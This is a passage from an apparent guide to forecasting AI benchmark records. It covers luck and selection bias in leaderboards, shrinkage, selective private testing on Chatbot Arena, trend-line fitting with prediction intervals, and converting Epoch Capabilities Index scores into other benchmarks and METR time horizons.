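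Ranking usually inflates the top score somewhat less on real benchmarks than in this example, because all the models take the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score rises together and the ranking doesn't change. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu and Thomadsen, 2026) presents a correction that allows for such shared errors. It estimates how much ranking inflates each score by using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the benchmark's own tasks. Across 14 benchmarks from five families, the correction for the top-ranked model ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. A forecaster can ignore a correction at the low end of that range, but one at the high end could account for a new record's entire lead over the previous one. The method needs results for individual tasks, and it assumes that those tasks are independent draws from one pool, which is doubtful for a benchmark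 with clusters of similar problems.

### Shrinking the lead

Most forecasters have only a table of final scores. They can still correct for luck by shrinkage, which moves a noisy score toward the average of its peers:

estimate = peer mean + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (score − peer mean)

Here, t is the standard deviation of the models' true abilities and s is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The fraction in brackets is the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences. If t is 2 and s is 1.5, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 2.25), or 0.64. A model that scores 4 points above its peers has an estimated true lead of 0.64 × 4, or about 2.6 points. In the example of ten equal models, t is zero, so the fraction is zero and the formula correctly estimates the winner's true ability as 150.

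The error s can be calculated from a published 90% interval, which is about 3.3 standard deviations wide. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI published an ECI of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which implies an s of about 2.1. The true spread t has to be calculated from the peers' scores, by subtracting s² from their variance. If their standard deviation is 2.5 and s is 1.5, then t² is 2.5² − 1.5², or 4, and t is 2.

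The leading models of September 2026 are a harder case. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The mean is 164 and the standard deviation is 2. If s is also 2, error alone could explain the whole spread, so t is zero and the formula puts all three models at 164. But three scores are far too few to estimate t. With a t of 2, which a larger group of peers might support, Astra's estimate would be 165. Astra was probably the best of the three by this measure, but its true lead was probably smaller than the published one.

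Epoch AI now estimates the ECI with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions and reports the average of the plausible values. Depending on those assumptions, the published score may already include some shrinkage, so applying the formula in full could overcorrect. The gaps between models are also more reliable than their separate intervals imply, because all the models share some errors. For the ECI, the formula is therefore better for checking how fragile a lead is than for calculating exact corrections.

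The formula assumes that true abilities follow a normal distribution around the peer mean, that the errors are independent and equally large for every model, and that the record holder belongs to the same group as its peers. If these assumptions hold, a forecaster needs no extra correction for having picked the top score. The peers should be models of the same tier from roughly the same months, because including models from two years ago would lower the peer mean and make the estimate for every new model too low.

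Shrinkage badly underestimates a model that is far ahead of its peers. Suppose earlier models on ARC-AGI-3 had averaged 10% in the Standard harness, with a true spread of 5 points and an error of 3. The formula would have cut Astra's 62.7% to about 49%, although a second run would almost certainly have come out near 62.7% again. The mistake is easy to spot here because the formula implies a standard deviation of √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points, for observed scores, and Astra's lead is nine times that. A sensible rule is to stop shrinking when the lead exceeds three times this standard deviation, which with t = 2 and s = 1.5 means a lead of more than 7.5 points.

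For smaller leads, the best remedy is another measurement. Two independent tests with an error of 1.5 each have a combined error of 1.06. This raises the fraction of the lead that remains from 0.64 to 0.78, so a 4-point average lead shrinks to 3.1 points instead of 2.6. A rerun on the same tasks is only a partial substitute because it isn't fully independent.

The corrected figure is the better starting level for forecasting the next model's ability, but the next record holder still has to beat the published record, luck included. If Astra's true level was 165 and the next model is truly two points better, that model should score about 167 on average, only one point above the published 166. A lucky record therefore tends to last longer and be beaten by a smaller margin, and rivals will appear to take longer to catch up.

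### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also create selection bias on purpose by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes determine a score on a scale similar to chess ratings. The researchers collected a sample of these contests between January and March 2025 and worked out which anonymous models belonged to which company. They identified ten private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's tested shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images.

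Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Releasing only the better version would have gained 38 points.

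The study also simulates a developer testing more and more versions of a model with an average score of 1200. In the main text, testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points, but the chapter summary gives an increase of about 100 points for only ten versions. These figures can't both be right, because the expected best score rises with the number of versions.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the simulation. It pointed out that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes come in. It also noted that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. It rejected the charge of favouritism, saying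 that any developer may test as many versions as Arena's system has room for.

The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible after thousands of votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27. Voting noise can't be that large after so many votes, so the simulation must include big real differences between versions. Arena is therefore probably right that luck adds little to a score with many votes. Its point about the identical copies is weaker, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting ordinary noise.

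Fresh votes also can't remove every advantage. If one of 27 versions has a style that Arena's voters happen to like, it will keep winning votes after release. Arena considers this a proper use of the leaderboard, since it helps developers find their best model. That view holds for a forecast of the next Arena score, but in a forecast of anything else the score will overstate how good the model is, because the developer chose the version partly for its appeal to these voters. In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this missed the point, because a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

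Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena did promise that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score will carry a "provisional" label until the model has 2,000 new votes. A forecaster should wait until the label is gone before adding the score to a series.

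### The best result across settings in the ECI

The ECI involves a milder version of the same selection. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, when a model has results at several reasoning settings or from several hosting providers, Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. An older edition of the index listed each setting separately, such as "GPT-5 mini (medium)", so the two editions don't belong in one series.

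Under this rule, a model's ECI can combine its maximum-effort score on one benchmark with its medium-effort score on another, so it may describe a level of performance that no single configuration reaches on all the benchmarks. Someone who plans to run the next model at one fixed setting should expect somewhat lower performance than its ECI implies.

The rule also favours models with more tested settings. If five settings are equally good and each score has an error of one percentage point, the highest of the five scores will be 1.2 points too high on average. On a benchmark such as WeirdML, where ten ECI points correspond to about 20 percentage points, that equals about 0.6 ECI points. The whole index would rise that much only if every benchmark were affected equally, and Epoch reduces the error on its own tests by running most models several times. Even so, the effect could decide which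 model holds the record, since GPT-5 Pro took it from GPT-5 by only 0.3 ECI points. A forecaster should check in Epoch's data how many settings each of the two models had before drawing conclusions from such a small lead.

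## Fitting a trend line through successive record scores

Once the records have passed these checks, the forecaster has a short list of dates and scores. The usual way to fit a line to them is ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the scores and the line, and which a spreadsheet can do in seconds. Forecasters with the same list disagree mainly because they choose different curves, begin the fit at different records, or project from different points.

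### Matching the curve to the measure

A straight line suits the Epoch Capabilities Index: score = a + bt, where t is the date and b is the gain in points per year. Epoch AI fits such a line to the 13 models that set the record between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record scores differ from the line by about one point on average, and the largest difference is for GPT-5 Pro, which scored 2.1 points below it.

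Time horizons grow exponentially, so the trend line should be fitted to their logarithm: log₂(horizon) = a + t/D, where D is the doubling time. METR measured Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 101 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. A straight line through the raw minutes, extended back to six months before Opus 4, gives an impossible horizon of −118 minutes. On the logarithmic scale, the same two values imply a doubling time of 112 days and a horizon of 32 minutes at that earlier date.

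A percentage needs an S-curve, and the most common choice is the logistic:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when the score reaches half the ceiling), and k sets the steepness of the curve. If the ceiling is 100% and p is the score in percent, the log of the odds, ln(p / (100 − p)), rises in a straight line, and the forecaster can fit that line instead of the curve.

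Several curves often fit the same records about equally well. A gently accelerating curve (a quadratic) through Epoch's 13 ECI records has a typical miss of 1.0 points, compared with 1.1 for the straight line, but this is no reason to prefer it, because an extra parameter always reduces the misses. The choice matters little for the next model, since the quadratic gives 166.4 for early September 2026 and the line gives 165.3. It matters a good deal for models a year later, since the forecasts for June 2027 are 180 and 176.

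A fairer way to compare curves is to test them on later data that they weren't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight candidates, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to an early stretch of data, measured its errors on all the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. On the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best performer was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster who wants only the next record can reasonably use one straight line through the recent period.

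### Why early scores cannot fix an S-curve

While scores are far below the ceiling, a logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint m is almost exactly an exponential, L·e^(−km)·e^(kt). Fitting the curve to these scores can determine k and the product L·e^(−km), but not L and m separately, because a low ceiling with an early midpoint produces nearly the same early scores as a high ceiling with a late midpoint.

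Suppose a benchmark's record starts at 1% and roughly doubles every three months. Two curves that match this have ceilings of 100% and 40%:

| Months after first score | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| 18 | 39.3% | 24.9% |
| 24 | 72.1% | 34.7% |

After six months, the two curves differ by less than 0.2 points. A score of 4% on a benchmark of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so even careful fitting can't tell them apart. Eighteen months later, one forecast is more than double the other. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, usually an audit of how many tasks are sound.

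A straight line does even worse here. If a record has risen from 2% to 5% in a year, a straight line takes another 31 years to reach 97%. Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) makes this point about tests of remote work and robotics, where a linear extrapolation might have put saturation decades or even centuries away. Erdil argues that extrapolation works better for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, he would estimate the difficulty from first principles, using quantities such as the computing power of the human brain and the available training data. He is writing about forecasts beyond a few years, and such estimates are far too coarse to predict the next model's score, but his warning about near-zero scores applies to short forecasts too.

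The record score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The correction explains little of the rise. If 42% of the original problems were faulty and no model could solve them, a score of 5% on the original set would be about 9% on a sound one. Anthropic's scores rose even faster. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and that Fable 5, released less than seven months later, scored 88%.

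A logistic curve through the first and last scores fits rather well in hindsight. It has its midpoint in January 2026 and gives 83% on the release date of GPT-5.5, which scored about 75%, and 91% on the release date of Fable 5. But a forecaster in July 2025 had only one score, about 5%, which was as consistent with a midpoint in 2030 as with one in 2026.

By June 2026 the next record had become much easier to forecast. The record had risen from about 75% to 88% in 47 days, and a straight line through those scores gives 112% for early September. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 97%, almost exactly Astra's score. The 75% was GPT-5.5's score and has a standard error of nearly seven points, but replacing it with 68% or 82% moves the logistic forecast only to 99% or 95%. The logistic curve's success is less impressive than it looks, because almost any reasonable S-curve gives a good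 forecast near the ceiling, and by then the benchmark is nearly saturated.

### A worked example with the ECI

Suppose a forecaster stands at the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and wants the record for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra. Epoch's September 2026 table contains six records from o1-mini to GPT-5:

| Model | Days after o1-mini | ECI | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
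| o1-mini | 0 | 136.6 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 96 | 142.7 | 141.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 144.6 | 145.3 |
| o3 | 216 | 147.1 | 145.9 |
| o3-pro | 271 | 147.5 | 148.0 |
| GPT-5 | 329 | 150.0 | 150.3 |

The line starts at 137.6 and rises by 14.0 points a year. The target date is day 721, so the forecast is 137.6 + 14.0 × 721/365, or about 165.4. Astra scored 166, so a line fitted to six scores predicted the result more than a year ahead with an error of less than one point.

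It would be a mistake to take that accuracy at face value.

These exact scores come from later refits of the index, so nobody had them in August 2025. An older edition of the index from Epoch AI, with models up to December 2025, has o3-pro at 148.8 instead of 147.5. In that edition, the same six models give a slope of 14.8 points a year and a forecast of 166.3. The two editions differ by about a point, so the refits alone don't explain the forecast's success.

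The start date matters more. The six records begin with the first reasoning models. Epoch did not publish its evidence that progress sped up around then until after GPT-5 was out, so a forecaster in August 2025 might just as well have fitted the line to every record since GPT-4 in March 2023. That line rises by 12.3 points a year and gives 161.4 for September 2026, nearly five points too low.

The measure was also chosen after the fact. Someone looking for a trend that held can choose from dozens of benchmarks, and the ECI is a natural choice partly because its line has been so steady. Another trend failed within months. *Think Fast*, which used data from 2019 to April 2026, measured the length of task that models can do when they have to answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that this length could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes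 by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the bottom of the team's wider range, eight minutes, was above the figure for 2028.

### Doubling times and start dates

METR's time horizons are more sensitive to the start date than the ECI. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its older task set and a new one:

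| Models released since | Older set, 170 tasks | Newer set, 228 tasks | Growth per year, newer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

On the newer set, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. The longer series averages slow early years with fast recent ones. The shorter series has few models, so a single high or low estimate can change its slope. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, puts the doubling time at about four months for models of 2024 and 2025 and three months for those of 2025 alone. METR's own figure since 2024 is three months, so forecasters who agree on the start year can still get different rates.

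The trend line also depends on the task set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early scores in a series and raising the later ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The first row of the table hardly changes because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept its old estimates for them.

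The formula for a projection is

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the newer set, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 182 days after it. Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. The forecasts for Opus 4.6 are:

| Doubling time | Starting from GPT-5 | Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 |
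|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 6.8 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 130.8 days | 9.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 88.6 days | 14.8 hours | 9.4 hours |

METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This falls between the forecasts that the two faster rates give when starting from GPT-5, and corresponds to a doubling time of 104 days. But all three forecasts were too low when starting from Opus 4.5, the natural choice because it had the highest horizon in METR's January table. Reporting only the GPT-5 forecasts would make the trend look more reliable than it was.

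The result doesn't show which rate was right, because the Opus 4.6 measurement is very uncertain so close to the limit of METR's tasks. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Even with the doubling time fixed at 131 days, that interval gives forecasts from 5 to 21 hours. Some of this error cancels out because both models were tested on many of the same tasks. Still, the GPT-5 interval spans a factor of four, which is more than the factor of 2.2 between six-month forecasts from the fastest and slowest rates.

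The older task set would have given a lower forecast even at the fastest rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on that set, so a doubling time of 108.9 days gives a forecast of 7.3 hours, about half the 14.8 hours from the newer set. A forecaster should take the starting horizon and the doubling time from the same task set, and make sure that the tester will use that set for the next model.

### The range around the line

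A fitted line needs two different ranges. The confidence interval covers the position of the line itself, that is, the average record to expect on a given date. The prediction interval covers one new record, which will land some distance above or below the line. For a straight line through n records, the prediction interval at date x is

ŷ ± t* × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here, ŷ is the forecast from the line. The typical miss, s, is the square root of the sum of squared misses divided by n − 2. We subtract 2 because fitting the line requires estimating two numbers from the data, its level and its slope. The multiplier t* comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the chosen probability and on n − 2. For a 90% interval, it is 2.13 with six records and 1.80 with 13.

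The 1 under the root accounts for the new record's own scatter around the line. The term 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's level, which shrinks as records accumulate. In the last term, x̄ is the average date of the records and the xᵢ are their individual dates. This term accounts for uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the forecast date's distance from x̄. The confidence interval has the same formula without the 1, so it is always narrower.

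For the six ECI records up to GPT-5, s is 1.11 points. The terms for the next record, GPT-5 Pro, and for Astra are:

| | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the line | 152.6 | 165.4 |
| New record's scatter | 1 | 1 |
| Level of the line | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Slope of the line | 0.59 | 4.02 |
| 90% confidence interval | 150.6 to 154.7 | 160.5 to 170.2 |
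| 90% prediction interval | 149.5 to 155.8 | 160.0 to 170.7 |
| Actual score | 150.3 | 166 |

GPT-5 Pro fell outside the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval, so a forecaster using the confidence interval would have counted an ordinary result as a surprise. Over a year ahead, the two intervals are almost the same, because uncertainty about the slope accounts for most of their width. The prediction interval for Astra is nearly eleven points wide, so the forecast that came within a point could easily have missed by four or five even with a sound method.

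More records make the range much narrower. With all 13 records up to Fable 5, the formula gives 162.9 to 167.7 for 3 September 2026. Epoch AI publishes a wider range for the same date, 162.0 to 170.8, because it allows for error in the ECI scores, which are estimates that the formula treats as exact. Epoch resamples the benchmark results 500 times, recalculates the index and refits the line each time, then combines the 500 forecasts, each with its own scatter. This accounts for errors that move many models' scores together, which don't show up as scatter around a single line.

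The simple formula gives a range of 165.5 to 170.5 for mid-November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 173.4, well above that range but just inside Epoch's. Gemini 4 Carbon, in second place at 169.8, was inside both. Neither range allows for a change in the trend itself.

### Records only, or all models

A line fitted to record scores predicts far too high a score for an ordinary release. The twenty models after Fable 5 averaged 154.7, while the record line for mid-July 2026 was at 163.4. Their scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

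Fitting a line to all models uses many more data points, and no model is included because of a lucky score. But the result depends on which models companies choose to release and Epoch AI chooses to test. If several companies release small, cheap models in the same month, the line drops even though the best models are no worse. A compromise is to fit only comparable models. For one of its tests, Epoch AI used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and left out minor variants. A series like this is better for forecasting one of those companies' next flagship than either the records or the full table.

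A trend line fitted through record scores gives more weight to periods when records came quickly. The first six ECI records spanned 11 months, and the last six spanned less than seven. Epoch also notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. To check for this, it converted the records into daily series, either by holding each record score until the next record or by drawing straight lines between them. Its broad conclusions held in every version.

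The daily series also shows that a forecast for a fixed date needs an adjustment. The line passes through the records on the days they were set, but on a randomly chosen day the standing record is usually some weeks old. From September 2024 to June 2026, it was 32 days old on average, and the line rose about 1.2 points every 32 days. A forecaster asked for the record on a certain date should therefore subtract about 1.2 points from the line's value, unless they know of a release planned for that day.

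### Projecting from the line or from the last record

A forecast can extend the trend line or apply its slope starting from the latest record. If the record is two points above the line, starting from the record makes the forecast two points higher for every future date. This assumes that later models will also score two points above the line, whereas extending the line treats the extra points as luck or a one-off.

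The seven ECI records after GPT-5 allow a small test. For each one, the line is refitted to the earlier records and the release date is taken as known. Forecasts from the line missed by 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.3 for projecting forward from the last record and 1.8 for repeating the last record unchanged. Projecting from the last record did slightly better than the line on squared error, which gives large misses more weight. Seven cases are too few to show which of two such close methods is better. Another reason to lean toward the line is that, across all 13 records, how far one record was above or below it had almost no relation to where the next one fell.

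Fable 5.2 makes it harder to choose how to extend the trend. Epoch's line gives about 171 for the highest ECI score among models on sale by 31 January 2027. Fable 5.2 already has 173.4, so that forecast is impossible unless a refit of the index lowers the scores. Starting from Fable 5.2 with the same slope gives 176.5. Adding Astra and Fable 5.2 to the trend-line fit raises the slope to about 15.3 points a year and the January forecast to 173, still just under the current record.

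Fable 5.2 was more than five points above the line, while no earlier record had been more than 2.1 points from it. A gap that large is unlikely to be only luck, so the forecaster shouldn't assume it will vanish with the next model. A sensible central forecast lies between the existing record and 176.5, with a real chance that no new model beats Fable 5.2 by the deadline. Part of the gap may come from comparing a November score with a September trend, so the forecaster should download the current edition of the index and refit the whole line before settling on a number.

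## Predicting a model's result on one test from its results on others

A new model usually comes out with scores on a handful of benchmarks, and the score a forecaster wants may not be among them. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, and in May 2026 it still had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A trend line based on release dates predicts the same score for any two models released on the same day, whatever their other scores. A forecaster can instead estimate a model's general ability from its published scores, then predict how a model of that ability would score on the missing test.

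### The formula behind the index

The ECI uses a formula that Ho and colleagues set out in their Rosetta Stone paper:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Ability and difficulty share one scale, which Epoch AI compares to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability moves past that point.

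The slope depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If a benchmark's 1,000 questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the same gain adds only a few correct answers. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the first kind of test is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability. A test with more varied questions covers a wider range, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

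GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166. For WeirdML, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, so the calculation is:

1. Ability minus difficulty: 166 − 145.4 = 20.6
2. Multiplied by the slope: 20.6 × 0.08 = 1.65
3. The exponential term: e^(−1.65) = 0.19
4. Expected score: 1 / (1 + 0.19) = 0.84, or 84%

ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, which gives 99%.

Inverting the formula gives a model's ability from its score p as D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α. A score of 80% on WeirdML implies an ECI of about 163, while 80% on ARC-AGI implies only 152. Near 100%, small differences in score change the estimate a lot. Scores of 97% and 99% on ARC-AGI imply abilities of 162 and 167, so a difference of two percentage points, which could easily be noise, shifts the estimate by five points. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

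### Fixing the scale and checking the fit

The fit estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, because none of them are known in advance. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the values that minimise the squared differences between expected and actual scores. With those values, the formula can predict the scores for the remaining pairs.

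The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding ten points to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so every expected score stays the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes has no effect either. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. The ECI instead assigns fixed values to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

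The fit has an R² of 0.86, so the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in scores. The mean squared error, which is more useful to a forecaster, is 0.0098. Its square root is about 0.10, so the typical miss is about ten percentage points. The formula does better on benchmarks with more data, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25.

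The forecast of 84% for Astra on WeirdML therefore needs a wide range. In Epoch's current version of the index, the standard deviation of a score is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If σ is ten percentage points, the standard deviation at 84% is about seven, and a 90% range runs from roughly 72% to 96%. Uncertainty about Astra's ability widens the range a little more, since an error of three ECI points in either direction would move the central figure to 80% or 87%.

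The evidence for an S-shape over a straight line is fairly weak. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.87. The two curves differ mainly near the ends, where the S-curve levels off gradually.

Predictions are least reliable for new, very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of these tests, because almost all the available scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. If so, the formula will tend to predict too low a score for the next strong model. The first good result on a test can then greatly change its estimated difficulty and the estimated ability of every other model tested on it.

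### What a single number leaves out

A single number doesn't describe a model completely, because the gaps between its predicted and actual scores on individual tests don't look like random noise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for tasks that mix text and images.

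Greg Burnham of Epoch AI studied the leftover variation with principal component analysis, a method for finding the few patterns that account for most of the differences in a table of scores. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that two components explained most of the variance. The first was close to the general ability that the index measures. The second, which he called "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Two models with the same general ability can therefore still differ predictably on a coding test.

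A forecaster can use this pattern to correct a prediction. Suppose a developer's last three models scored 4, 7 and 7 points above the formula's predictions on a coding benchmark. A sensible forecast for the next model adds most of the 6-point average to the formula's prediction, but not all of it, because three models are a small sample and the developer may have changed its training.

Adding more abilities to the formula is harder. A version of the index from August 2026 gave each model four abilities, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores better than a version with a single ability. But its data covered only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated fits produced different sets of four abilities. The results became consistent only after the index's developers added assumptions, such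 as that successive models in a family usually improve.

A model's "general" ability, as measured by an index, depends on which tests go into it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their tests lean toward mathematics and reasoning. They note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index 100 times, the estimated pace of progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54.

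Developers may tune their models to the tests they advertise, which would make those scores a poor guide to other tests. Ho and colleagues checked this by estimating models' abilities separately on nine recent benchmarks that a leading developer had reported at least once and on ten that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison averages over all developers, so it doesn't rule out heavy tuning by particular ones.

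### When the overall leader is not the best at software

For some subjects, a forecaster can use a narrower index. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only its mathematics scores or only its software scores. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

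In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind on the software index. Someone who used the general index to predict a coding contest would have favoured GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model on the software index. In the middle of the curve, a three-point index gap corresponds to about 16 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about six on one as shallow as WeirdML.

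OpenAI nevertheless announced Astra as state of the art in software engineering. Epoch's software index doesn't settle whether it is, because a model needs only two software benchmarks to get a score and a three-point difference may be within the error. Still, the software index predicts the next result on a similar coding test better than Epoch's general index does.

Another example is AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, on which Astra led with 69% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was third on the ECI at the time, but it scored 60%, behind the open-weight model GLM-5.3 at 62%.

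These subject indexes can show a sudden jump in one subject, or a developer's models moving from below average to above average in it. Comparing the indexes can't tell us whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Converting the index into a time horizon

Ho and colleagues also used their ability estimates to predict METR's time horizons. They took the models that METR had measured, fitted a line to about 60% of them, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. The result was:

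time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, the fitted line gives 181 minutes, about a third higher than METR's figure at the time, 137. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an ability of 2.22, it gives 37 minutes, about a quarter lower than METR's figure of about 50. Either model may have been among those used to fit the line.

This conversion had an R² of 0.85 on the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had at least five models in common with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, which makes a high figure much easier to get by chance. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R² even though it resembles METR's software tasks, meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

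An R² of 0.85 overstates how well the next model's result can be predicted, because both measures rise over time. Much of the correlation comes from new models being better than old ones at nearly everything, which the forecaster already knows. They need to predict the difference between two models released in the same month, and the correlation there is probably weaker. Even without this problem, an R² of 0.85 leaves a lot of error. If the horizons in the sample had a standard deviation of two doublings, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.7 in either direction.

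The conversion clearly fails for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set an ECI record in March 2025. Epoch AI scores it only 2.4 points below o3, the next record holder. The formula predicts a horizon of 108 minutes for o3 and 75 to 80 minutes for Gemini. METR estimated 39 minutes for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, well below o3 and about half of the formula's prediction.

ECI and METR's time horizon measure different abilities. As a reader's comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, a higher ECI requires progress on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models, while a longer METR horizon requires more consistent success at long coding tasks. A model can gain many index points from science questions and images without getting better at finding its own mistakes two hours into a programming job. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the earlier Gemini model's shortfall on SWE-bench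 Verified gave the forecaster some warning.

### Two horizons forecast in February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex almost immediately after. A forecaster tried to estimate both models' time horizons before METR published them. The forecaster first asked their Twitter followers, whose answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for Codex.

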